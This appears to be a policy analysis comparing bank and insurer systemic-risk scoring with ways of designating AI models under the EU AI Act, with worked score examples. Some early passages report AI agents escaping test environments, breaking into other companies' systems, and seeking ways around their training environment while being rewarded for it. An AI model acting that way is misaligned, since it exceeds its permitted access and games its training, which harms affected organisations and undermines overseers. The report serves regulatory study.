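A cyber test would have been a more relevant indicator, but OpenAI was running one when the break-in happened. Testing a model that can escape its test environment is itself dangerous, so a regulator would have to require secure test conditions before it had the score showing they were necessary. A hard test might also have been falsely reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy but took part in the July intrusion.

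The earliest warning came from the models' behaviour during training. Axios reports that in one training run OpenAI's agents increasingly looked for ways around their environment when their tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. This is evidence of a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, which compute and test scores are used to estimate. Neither the EU's Annex XIII nor the American state laws use such evidence to decide which models to cover. However, only the developer sees it, and a company that reported it honestly might appear more dangerous than one that never checked.

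One break-in can show that an indicator would have missed a danger, as reach would have, but it can't show that an indicator works in general. The other attacks of 2026 are even weaker evidence. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't name the models. Until investigators name them, nobody can check how large or widely used they were.

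### Which harms grow with the number of users

Reach is the most important indicator for some harms, most clearly influence on opinion, although it was useless in the Hugging Face case. A rough measure of a model's total influence is its effect per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. In the 2025 study, the effect per conversation differed by a factor of at most 1.4 between the four companies' models, while the number of people who use them can differ by a factor of thousands. A model that shifts opinions by 9 points in each of 10 million conversations has 75 times the total influence of one that shifts them by 12 points in each of 100,000.

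Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note in the 2026 paper that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness. The point is stronger because the effects fade, and a model that people consult every day can renew them. Exposure also multiplies the small biases that worry Röttger and colleagues, whose proposal for counting users fits this kind of harm well.

Dependence also grows with use, but user numbers are a poor measure of it. A better measure is how many organisations would have to stop work if a model failed, and for how long. A hundred hospitals that had built a model into their records might need months to replace it, while ten million people who use a chatbot for recipes would switch to another within minutes. There appears to be no published measurement of how long businesses would take to replace a particular model, so a regulator would have to ask them.

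A third harm arises when many institutions make the same error. Suppose a person applies to five lenders, and each lender's software wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the five programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them reject the same good applicant is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. If all five lenders use the same model with the same information, the chance is 5%. Among a million good applicants, the number rejected by every lender rises from none or one to about 50,000, even though no lender has become less accurate.

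Real lenders would fall somewhere between these extremes, because different models often learn from similar data. The useful indicator here is a model's share of one kind of decision, such as decisions on loans or job applications in one country. A count of the model's users would not measure this share, because the applicants don't use the model themselves.

The chance that a model's users include a serious attacker levels off as the number of users grows. If one user in a million wants to carry out a serious attack, the chance is 1% with 10,000 users, 63% with a million, and almost 100% with ten million. More users may then bring more attackers, but one could be enough for a catastrophe. The calculation also treats attackers as random users. A determined attacker will look for the most useful model, even if few people have heard of it, so capability and access matter more than popularity.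 Incidents can also happen without a malicious user, as the one involving the Hugging Face agents did.

### How a company releases a model

Developers who publish a model's parameters can't recall them, monitor their use or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Publication is also the easiest indicator to check, since anyone can see the parameters.

Two models with the same cyber score can differ greatly in harm potential, depending on how they are released. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off. For a closed model, the result of such a test is close to the most capability a customer could get by defeating the safeguards. If a model's parameters are published, anyone with enough computing power already has that capability.

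Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open model in cyber tests at the time. AISI found that it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks a little over half to about a third as long as the best model can.

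If the same delay holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI also thinks comparable open models may appear in 2027. The "within a year of the best" rule, which GLM-5.2 stopped meeting in November, suits open models badly because copies of a model stay in circulation after it leaves the category.

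Publishing a model's parameters has benefits that harm indicators don't measure. Outside researchers can examine an open model, and Hackenburg and colleagues could give their models identical training only because the parameters were public. Publication is therefore a poor reason to designate a weak model, but it justifies using a lower cut-off for dangerous abilities and finishing the tests before the developer publishes.

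### Indicators and the harms they track

The ratings below are judgments of how well each indicator predicts the harm beside it. "Strong" means that experiments have measured the harm itself or something close to it.

| Indicator | Harm it tracks | Best evidence | Strength | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Persuasion, loosely | 1.59 more points for each tenfold increase (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Moderate among models with identical later training, weak among companies' own models | Similar comparisons for biology and cyberattacks |
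| Factual claims per conversation | Persuasion | 89% of the variation between 13 groups (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Strong, but only in paid surveys | Measurements from ordinary use |
| Trials with novices | Help with biological weapons | 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, range 0.74 to 2.62 (Hong and colleagues) | Moderate for mid-2025 models | Trials with newer models and with trained biologists |
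| Cyber tests | Attacks on computer networks | Zero Energy solved in every completed run by two models (AISI) | Strong for undefended networks | Tests against active defenders, and harder tests |
| Safety benchmarks | Several, including manipulation and loss of control | Early tests that Vanschoren reviews | Weak | Proof that scores predict behaviour outside the test |
| Autonomy and tool access | Damage by agents that act alone | The Hugging Face break-in (Avcioglu) | Weak, one case | A count of similar agents that did no harm |
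| Behaviour during training | Damage by agents that act alone | Warning signs before the break-in (Axios) | Weak, one case from one company | Reports in a common form from all developers |
| Reach | Bias, mass persuasion, dependence, repeated errors | Exposure varies more than persuasiveness (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Moderate for persuasion, untested for the rest | Users per model, time to switch, share of decisions |
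| Release method | Misuse that the developer can no longer stop | Open models four to seven months behind in cyber tests (AISI) | Strong on loss of control, weak on resulting harm | Records of attacks that used published models |

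## How the figures are reported, checked and published

Companies that sell AI models already have many of the measurements that regulators still lack, such as the number of people who use each model. Banks also had most of their thirteen indicators in their own records before supervisors made them report on a common form. A regulator that wants to use these figures has to decide who reports them, who checks them and who may see them.

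### A bank's figures, from template to list

The Basel Committee gives all banks the same spreadsheet to fill in. For data from the end of 2025, it comes with 59 pages of instructions that define every line, and a file of official exchange rates so that all banks convert amounts in the same way. Supervisors have needed more than a decade to settle what a bank should count. The instructions ran to 29 pages for the first template, which covered the end of 2012, and to 65 pages for the end of 2022.

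Banks send the completed template to their national supervisor, which validates the data, according to the Basel Committee's *The G-SIB assessment methodology* (2014). Banks must also publish their indicators, normally within four months of the end of the financial year. The Committee and the supervisors review the data from June to August, and the Committee calculates the scores in August. The FSB publishes the list in November, nearly eleven months after the date the figures refer to.

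The review can lead a bank to correct a figure it has already published. The Basel Committee reports that differences between the published and corrected figures have typically been too small to move a bank into another bucket. A bank must still publish the accurate figures in the quarter after the Committee finishes its calculation.

The Committee then publishes on its website the indicator values of each bank in the main sample, in euros, along with the sample totals, the cut-off and the bucket boundaries. With these, anyone can recompute a bank's score in a spreadsheet. If the bank's official bucket differs from the one they calculated, the cause is either a late correction or the judgment of supervisors.

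Recomputing a bank's score checks the arithmetic but not the amounts that went into it. An outsider can compare some of those amounts, such as Level 3 assets, with the bank's audited accounts. For others, such as the value of payments, the public has to trust the supervisor's checks.

Large American banks also file the Federal Reserve's systemic risk report, form FR Y-15, every quarter. It covers the Basel indicators and the short-term wholesale funding used in the second American score. The Federal Reserve publishes the reports, so outsiders can see whether a bank's figures dip in December and recover in March. The Basel data can't reveal that kind of window dressing because they include only one figure a year.

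### Why one correction changes every score

Each bank's amounts are part of the sample totals, so a correction by one bank changes the scores of all the others. For example, if Bank A finds that it left €24 billion of Level 3 assets out of its end-2024 template and corrects the figure, Bank B's score changes even though Bank B's own figures stay the same.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
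|---|---|---|
| Bank A's Level 3 assets | €30 billion | €54 billion |
| Bank B's Level 3 assets | €50 billion | €50 billion |
| Sample total | €756 billion | €780 billion |
| Bank A's score on this indicator | 397 | 692 |
| Bank B's score on this indicator | 661 | 641 |

The indicator has a weight of one fifteenth, so Bank A's final score rises by about 20 points and Bank B's falls by 1.4. If Bank B's score was 230.4 before, it is now 229.0, which moves the bank from the second bucket to the first and cuts its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 1% because of another bank's mistake. This is why the Committee needs a joint review before it calculates the scores. An error in one AI developer's compute figure affects only that developer's models, since the EU compares each model with a fixed threshold.

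### An AI model's figures, from estimate to notification

The EU collects training compute figures model by model rather than in an annual reporting round. According to the European Commission's online Q&A, developers are expected to estimate a model's total training compute before starting a large pre-training run. If they know the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

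A developer that expects to stay below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to ask for the compute figure for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Bank supervisors collect data more widely. Even some banks that the Committee does not score publish their indicators, so supervisors can see which banks are approaching the sample.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which includes training compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers that release a model openly are exempt if the model poses no systemic risk. The Code of Practice provides a standard template, the Model Documentation Form. It has fields for parameters, input and output types, training data, compute and energy use, and specifies who may receive each item. For compute, the AI Office can obtain a figure with two significant digits, such as 3.8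 × 10^25 FLOP, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. Officials who receive the form must keep it confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require them to.

This form is the closest AI equivalent of the Basel template, but signing the Code is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can document their models in another way. Signatories may also choose their own method of estimating compute, whereas the Basel instructions prescribe one definition for everyone.

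### The missing public list

Under Article 52, the European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public as of December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify took effect.

The Commission must know the names of at least some developers of models with systemic risk. It has received information from the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and discussed their risk assessments with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In its first formal requests for information, the AI Office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions, so it had some way to identify them.

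Even a published list would be hard to check. Because versions from the same pre-training run count as one model, the European Commission concedes that outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell whether a release is a new model. A release from late 2026 could count as a version of a model already on the market before August 2025, and its developer would then have until August 2027 to comply. A well-known model might therefore be missing from the list because its developer failed to notify, because the transition period still applies, or because the Commission accepted the developer's arguments. Readers could tell these cases apart only if the Commission published the reason.

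### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the earlier date is more likely.

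Mondaq describes two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies because they had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks with the AI Office. They had to supply those summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. According to Borak's report, the more than 30 companies, based in the United States, Europe and Asia, were asked about the topics in both sets. The Commission has not named the recipients.

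According to Mondaq's description, neither set of requests covered training compute or user numbers. Those priorities were reasonable, since the requests came weeks after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. But the Commission's first use of its powers did little to check training compute, the figure on which the classification of models mostly depends.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the Act's heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about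 compute and test results.

The figures do depend on developers' declarations, but the Commission has legal powers to check them. It can demand documents, fine a developer for incorrect answers and evaluate a model itself. According to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, it can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

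Businesses that build on a model can also complain, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, not of the duty to notify in Article 52. These businesses would rarely know how much compute went into the model.

The Commission mainly lacks staff. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than the whole AI Office now employs. By contrast, bank supervisors in about 20 countries share the work of checking some 80 templates, which come from banks their inspectors already knew.

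### What outsiders can verify

| Question | Global bank | AI model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Is it designated? | Yes, from the FSB's list each November | No public list |
| What are its indicator values? | All thirteen, in euros | Only what the developer chooses to publish, or what another law requires |
| Can an outsider repeat the calculation? | Yes | Only if the developer publishes parameters and training tokens, or chips and hours |
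| Who checked the inputs? | The national supervisor, with audited accounts as a partial cross-check | The developer, unless the AI Office asks |
| Does another company's error matter? | Yes, slightly, through the totals | No |

Outsiders can check an AI model's published figures more easily than a bank's. Meta disclosed the number of parameters and training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can calculate its training compute with one multiplication. They can also download the model to confirm the parameter count, but they have to trust Meta on the token count.

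### Estimating compute from outside

For most leading models, the public depends on Epoch AI's estimates, which vary in quality with the evidence. When a developer has published enough about the model or the chips, Epoch AI can use the two methods in the Commission's guidelines. It can also work from a reported training cost, dividing it by an assumed price for an hour of computing. If none of this information is available, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's benchmark scores.

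The benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If it gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. An estimate has to be above 2.2 × 10^25 or below 4.5 × 10^24 for an average error not to put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, and about half of all errors could well be larger than average. The Commission expects developers' estimates to be within 30%.

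An error of this size would make the bank score useless. If a bank's score of 200 were accurate only to within a factor of 2.2, the true value could be as low as 91, too low for designation, or as high as 440, in the fourth bucket. The error matters less for the EU's rule, because training compute varies by factors of thousands across AI models and most models are far from the threshold.

Outside estimates can therefore help the Commission find developers that should have notified it. If Epoch AI puts a model at 10^26 FLOP and its developer has not notified the Commission, the Commission has good grounds for a formal request. The estimates are too rough to support a decision, however. The benchmark method would also overestimate the compute of a developer that found a more efficient way of training, because Epoch AI would mistake better methods for more compute.

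### Published user counts

User numbers are public where another law requires them. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU every six months. For ChatGPT search, which looks up information on the web, OpenAI reported about 41.3 million for the six months to 31 March 2025 and about 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September 2025. The second figure is well above the law's 45 million threshold for special duties.

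Under the law, anyone who submits at least one query to a search engine in a month and sees results is an active user. Companies should avoid counting a person twice for using both a phone and a computer where they can, but they do not have to track individuals to do so. They may exclude automated visitors if they can identify them without further tracking. The published number is the average of six monthly totals, so for a service that is growing quickly it will be well below the current level. OpenAI, like all companies covered by this rule, counts its own users.

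A more basic problem for designating an AI model is that the figure covers one feature of a product rather than a model. It leaves out people who chat with ChatGPT without searching the web and those who reach OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. Several models may also have answered the searches during those six months. Readers can tell from the figure that OpenAI's models reached well over 100 million people in the EU in 2025, but not how many of them used GPT-5.

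Reporting under the Digital Services Act shows that a company can count its users on a fixed schedule, under a legal definition, without disclosing anything that obviously harms its business. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly figures for each model. These would require more detailed records than the Act does, but a company that bills customers by model already has many of them.

### What an auditor would need for each criterion

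Annex XIII lists seven criteria, most of which are hard to audit because they are undefined or because the data are spread over several companies. The table splits the third criterion into compute and its substitutes, because compute is much better defined.

| Criterion | Who holds the data | Is there an agreed definition? | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The developer, or everyone if the model is public | Yes, apart from models that use only some parameters for each token | The model's files |
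| Data set | The developer | For size, roughly, in tokens. For quality, none | Training logs, samples of the data and the filtering rules |
| Training compute | The developer and the owner of the chips | Yes, in the Commission's guidelines, with a choice of methods | Chip-hour records, invoices and training logs |
| Cost, time or energy | The developer, the owner of the chips and the electricity supplier | No | Contracts and meter readings for the right period |
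| Modalities | Anyone with access to the model | Mostly | Access to the model |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | Whoever runs the tests | No agreed set of tests | The model, the questions, the prompts and the software around the model |
| Business users | The developer and companies that resell access | Partly. The Act counts registered firms based in the EU | Customer registers from all sellers, with duplicates removed |
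| Registered end users | The developer and every company whose app uses the model | No rule on how active a user must be | Account records from all these companies |

Training compute does best in this comparison because a developer that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with the cloud company. Several of the largest developers own their data centres, so no cloud company holds records of their computing. For these developers, an auditor would have to rely on chip purchase records and electricity bills, which set an upper limit on the computing a company could have done but don't show how much went to each model.

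The definition of energy use may take a while. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that a Commission document from early 2026 gave low priority to a method for estimating energy use and to the rules on criteria for designating models. Without the rules on criteria, an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its own definition of a business user, but not that two developers had used the same one.

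The data set is the only criterion on which the Act requires all developers to publish something. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, found no meaningful summaries for the GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral 3 models in December 2025, four months after the rules took effect. By August 2026 there were 39 summaries and about 20 were still missing, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. AIAL assessed 38 of them and mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The grades reflect AIAL's own standards, but the count alone shows that developers published little under the legal duty until enforcement was close.

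Benchmarks are the criterion that an outsider can check without the developer's records, at least for a model on sale, but it is difficult to reproduce the conditions of the original test. To measure dangerous abilities, an auditor also needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. Testing an unreleased model depends on the developer's cooperation or a formal request.

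### Secrecy and ranges

Developers have an interest in keeping some of these figures private. If competitors suspected that a model had 400 billion parameters, and its developer published a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, they could work out that it had trained on about 16 trillion tokens, which is a useful part of the training recipe. The duty to notify can also apply before training ends, so a list that the Commission updated immediately could reveal products that a company had not announced.

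Security is a separate reason to withhold some information. Detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities could show a criminal which model to choose, and published test questions soon lose their value. A description of how a company guards its model's parameters would help people steal them.

These arguments justify withholding details from the public, but not from a regulator that has to keep them confidential. They are also a weak defence of the missing list, because competitors would learn hardly anything from seeing a model already on sale listed as posing systemic risk. The Commission could protect unannounced products by adding each model to the list on the day of its release.

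The regulator could hold exact values and publish ranges. The Model Documentation Form already works this way between the AI Office and national authorities. A public range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would show that the model was above the legal threshold while leaving the number of training tokens uncertain by a factor of ten. The range has to begin at the threshold, because a range of 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 would protect the developer without showing the public whether the model was above the threshold.

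Ranges can also be too wide to be useful. In the Commission's template for training-data summaries, one of the options for the amount of text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, that corresponds to between 2.4 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's training compute could therefore be far too low for it to count as general-purpose under the Commission's rough guide, or more than twice the level at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities.

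Someone outside the company still has to check that a model is in the right range, since the public can't. An independent auditor or the Commission's scientific panel could see the exact figures under a duty of confidentiality and publish only whether the range is correct.

Ranges work for a fixed threshold, but not for a score based on shares, like the one for banks. Suppose three models each have a published range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. One model's share of their total could be as low as 5%, if it is at the bottom of the range and the others are at the top, or as high as 83%, in the opposite case.

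## A Basel-style score applied to AI models: a worked example

A regulator with reliable figures for every AI model would still have to decide how to combine them. One option is the Basel formula, which scores a bank by averaging its share of the total for each of several indicators.

### Four invented models and three rules

The four models below are invented. The test measures a dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

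| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | Business users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | 70 | 200,000 |
| B | 8 × 10^24 | 60 | 2,000 |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | 95,000 |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | 10 | 3,000 |

A is a leading general model. B is a small model with specialised training and few customers, C is ordinary but popular, and D was trained with a lot of compute but is neither capable nor popular. A regulator would probably want to designate A and B for what they could help a criminal do, and C because so many firms depend on it. It would have little reason to designate D.

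A compute cut-off of 10^25 FLOP catches models A and C, but it also catches D and misses B, the second most dangerous model on the test.

To apply the Basel formula, the regulator divides each model's figure on each indicator by the total for all four models and multiplies by 10,000. The totals are 5.58 × 10^26 FLOP, 160 test points and 300,000 business users. B's share of the test points, for example, is 60 ÷ 160 × 10,000 = 3,750 basis points. The regulator then takes the plain average of each model's three shares as its score, rounding only at the end, as the Basel Committee does for banks.

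| Model | Compute share | Test share | User share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,961 | 4,375 | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| B | 143 | 3,750 | 67 | 1,320 |
| C | 358 | 1,250 | 3,167 | 1,592 |
| D | 538 | 625 | 100 | 421 |

With a cut-off of 1,500, the score catches A and C. It correctly leaves out D, but it also misses B.

Under a third rule, a model qualifies if any one of its shares is above 3,000. A qualifies on all three indicators, B on the test and C on its users. D does not qualify, because its highest share is 625. This is the result the regulator wanted.

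| Rule | Designated | Not designated |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | A, C, D | B |
| Average share above 1,500 | A, C | B, D |
| Any one share above 3,000 | A, B, C | D |

The cut-offs, like the models, are invented, and an average with a cut-off of 1,000 would also have included A, B and C. But a cut-off low enough to include B also includes unremarkable models. A model with 13.2% of every total would get the same score as B, and it would need only about 21 points on the test, 40,000 business users and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

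### How a low value offsets a high one

B's average falls below the cut-off of 1,500 because its few users and low compute offset its test result. If the other three models' figures stayed the same, B would need 76 points on the test to be designated, more than A scored. A perfect 100 would bring its average to only 1,737.

Statisticians call this compensability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of two countries rated on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although conditions in the two countries would be very different.

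The weights in an average therefore determine how much of one indicator offsets a given amount of another. With equal weights in the four-model example, 1% of each indicator's total adds the same amount to the score, so 1.6 points on the dangerous-capability test count as much as 3,000 business users or 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators who chose equal weights would be adopting these equivalences, though few would defend them if they saw them written down.

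Whether a low score on one indicator should offset a high score on another depends on the harm. Mass persuasion needs both a persuasive model and a large audience, so a small audience should lower the score. Help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model and one determined user, so the number of other users hardly matters. Averaging the indicators therefore works moderately well for mass persuasion and badly for biological weapons.

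Where a surplus on one indicator should make up for a deficit on another only in part, OECD suggests the geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. In the example with two countries, it gives 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. Applied to the AI models, it makes the problem worse:

- A: 6,393
- B: 330
- C: 1,124
- D: 323

B now scores almost the same as D. The geometric mean penalises low values, which makes sense when a low value means bad schools or dirty air. For dangerous models, high values are the concern, so the penalty works in the wrong direction. The geometric mean does suit harms that need several conditions at once. Requiring every condition, as the American state laws do, is a stricter version of the same idea.

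A formula can also give more weight to high values. Squaring each share, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives B a score of 2,167 and C a score of 1,976, so B overtakes C and both pass a cut-off of 1,500. The any-one-suffices rule gives high values the most weight, because only the highest share counts.

### The price of letting one indicator decide

Each indicator that can trigger designation on its own adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of three indicators flags 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent. The rule then flags 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, of harmless models. With seven indicators, as in the EU's Annex XIII, it would flag about 30%. A regulator would have to set each cut-off higher than it would for a single-indicator rule, or give developers a quick way to show that an alarm was false.

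Designating a model by any one share also works badly over time, because a share depends on the other models' figures. If A gained 20,000 business users, C's share would fall from 3,167 to 2,969 and C would no longer qualify, although just as many firms would depend on it.

The effect on the capability test is more serious, because each additional dangerous model makes the others look less dangerous. Suppose developers released six more models that each scored 60, as B did. B's share of the test points would fall to 1,154 and A's to 1,346, so none of the eight high-scoring models would be above 3,000 on the test.

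For a dangerous capability, a fixed threshold on the test is better than a share. A rule that designated any model with at least 50 test points or 50,000 business users would catch A, B and C no matter how many other models there were.

### Scaling

Training compute varies far more between models than a test score can. A used 62.5 times as much as B, so A gets 90% of all the compute points and the other three models share the rest. The compute indicator therefore sets A apart but barely distinguishes between the other three. For example, D used nearly four times as much compute as B, but this adds only 131 points to its average.

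The usual remedy for such skewed data is to take logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal distances. But a regulator can't simply replace compute with its logarithm and calculate shares as before, because the shares would then depend on the unit of compute. If the regulator counts in single FLOP, A's share is 2,608 and B's is 2,432. If it counts in units of 10^24 FLOP, the same models have shares of 4,230 and 1,415.

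The OECD gives a similar example with temperature and humidity. A country's composite score rises slightly from one year to the next when temperatures are in Celsius and falls slightly when they are in Fahrenheit.

To avoid this, the regulator can rescale the logarithms so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest 100, which makes the unit irrelevant. It can also use only each model's rank, or divide each indicator by its standard deviation, as Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon proposed for the bank score. The table applies all three methods to the four models, with equal weights.

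| Method | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shares | 6,667 | 1,320 | 1,592 | 421 | A, C, B, D |
| Logarithms of compute and users, everything rescaled from 0 to 100 | 100 | 28 | 41 | 14 | A, C, B, D |
| Ranks, with 4 for the highest | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | A, C, D, B |
| Shares divided by their standard deviation | 2.53 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.19 | A, B, C, D |

B comes second, third or last depending on the method. It comes last when models are scored by rank, because it has the least compute and the fewest users, and ranks don't reflect how far ahead of C and D it is on the test. Dividing by the standard deviation helps B because the test results are the least spread out, so they gain influence relative to compute and users.

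None of these methods is correct for every purpose. Extreme values hardly affect ranks, which is useful if those values are probably mistakes, but for AI models an extreme value may be what the regulator is looking for. Statisticians sometimes trim the highest values instead. Cutting A's compute to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the next highest figure, would shrink the total and so raise the other models' shares, increasing B's average to 1,575, just above the cut-off, and D's to 1,378. A limit on the share itself, like the one on the substitutability category in the bank score, would lower A's score and leave the others unchanged.

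### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose the regulator adds training cost as a fourth indicator with the same weight as the others, and every developer paid the same price for computing. Each model's share of cost then equals its share of compute. The scores become 7,241 for A, 1,026 for B, 1,283 for C and 450 for D. C falls below 1,500, so the score now designates only A, although the models are unchanged and the cost indicator adds no new information about them.

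Compute makes up half of the new score, up from a third of the old one. As the OECD explains, when two indicators move together, whatever they both measure gets their combined weight. In an equally weighted score built from Annex XIII, the overlapping criteria of parameters, data and compute would together make up three sevenths, or 43%, leaving the rest for the other criteria, including capability and reach.

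Dropping every correlated indicator would be a mistake too. In one of the handbook's examples, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website have a correlation of 0.88. They may still describe different things, so statistics alone aren't enough to decide whether to keep both. Likewise, dangerous capability tends to rise with compute, but the capability test is worth keeping because the two indicators give different results for models like B.

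Statistical weighting can make matters worse. Hobbhahn and colleagues used principal component analysis for their capability score. One weakness the OECD lists for this method is that it minimises the contribution of indicators that do not move with the others. In the four-model example, compute and users have a correlation of 0.89, while the test's correlation is only 0.65 with compute and 0.49 with users. The method would therefore give the test the lowest weight, about 30%. Four models are far too few for a serious analysis, but the method would also tend to give the test the lowest weight in a larger sample with the same pattern.

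Equal weights avoid that problem but still express a judgment. The OECD warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence for the choice, and recommends varying the weights to see how much the result changes. Here it changes a good deal. If the test's weight rises above a third and compute and users split the rest equally, B passes the cut-off of 1,500 once that weight reaches about 38%, and C drops out above 51%. The average gives the desired result only between those two values, and a regulator could not find them without first deciding which models to designate.

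### The insurers' score

Insurance supervisors have tried to base weights on how harm arises. In July 2013 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets international standards for insurance regulation, adopted a score for identifying global systemically important insurers. The score, set out in *Global Systemically Important Insurers* (2013), uses the same formula as the bank score but very different weights.

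| Category | Weight for insurers (2013) | Weight for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% | 20% |
| Activity abroad | 5% | 20% |
| Interconnectedness | 40% | 20% |
| Substitutability | 5% | 20% |
| Non-traditional and non-insurance activities | 45% | Not used |
| Complexity | No separate category | 20% |

Size got a low weight partly because it can make an insurer safer. An insurer that covers many unrelated risks, such as house fires in different countries, has steadier losses than one that covers a few. Customers of a failed insurer can also usually find cover elsewhere, since new firms enter the market quickly. The supervisors wanted to avoid double counting too, because several other indicators rose with size.

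Traditional insurance is also less exposed to runs than banking, because an insurer generally pays only after an insured event, and claims may take years to settle. The supervisors found no evidence that traditional insurance had caused or amplified systemic risk in the financial crisis. They were more worried about insurers that guaranteed other companies' debts, sold credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) or relied on short-term borrowing. They therefore gave these activities the largest weight.

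Two invented insurers show the difference this makes. The first is large and traditional, with 10% of the total in each of size, activity abroad and substitutability, but 1% in each of interconnectedness and non-traditional activities. The second has 2% in each of the first three categories and 8% in each of the last two. With equal weights, the first scores 6.4% and the second 4.4%. With the 2013 weights, the first scores 2.35% and the second 7.1%.

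The reasoning supports the order of the weights better than their exact values. IAIS reports that it chose the weights after reviewing various scenarios, but does not explain why non-traditional activities got 45% instead of 35% or 55%.

The supervisors still used size to help decide which insurers to examine. They collected data from 50 insurers, mostly those with at least $60 billion in assets and some business abroad, or at least $200 billion and little business abroad. They then added a few by judgment, such as insurers that specialise in financial guarantees. A regulator could use a compute cut-off in the same way, to decide which models to test, as long as it could add models like B.

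### Weights for one harm at a time

An AI regulator that followed the insurers' example would have to start from a particular harm, and the weights would depend on that harm. The next table uses two sets of invented weights. The misuse score gives 80% to the test, and the dependence score gives 80% to business users. In both scores, the other two indicators get 10% each.

| Model | Misuse score | Dependence score |
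|---|---|---|
| A | 5,063 | 6,667 |
| B | 3,021 | 443 |
| C | 1,353 | 2,694 |
| D | 564 | 196 |

With a cut-off of 1,500 on either score, the regulator designates A and B for misuse, A and C for dependence, and leaves D out. This combines averaging within each score with the any-one-suffices rule across the two scores. An irrelevant indicator alone can't trigger designation, and a low score for one harm doesn't cancel a high score for the other. The regulator would also know why it had designated each model, which would help it choose each developer's duties. Protecting the parameters from theft matters more for B, and a plan for keeping customers' services running matters more for C.

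### Why the insurers' list ended

A 2016 revision abandoned the concept of non-traditional and non-insurance activities, the category with the largest weight in the insurers' score, and shifted the focus to the features of particular insurance products, according to Mondaq's *International insurance body announces new standards for identifying globally important insurers*. The FSB decided not to name any insurers in 2018, as Investment Executive reported, and formally ended the annual list in December 2022.

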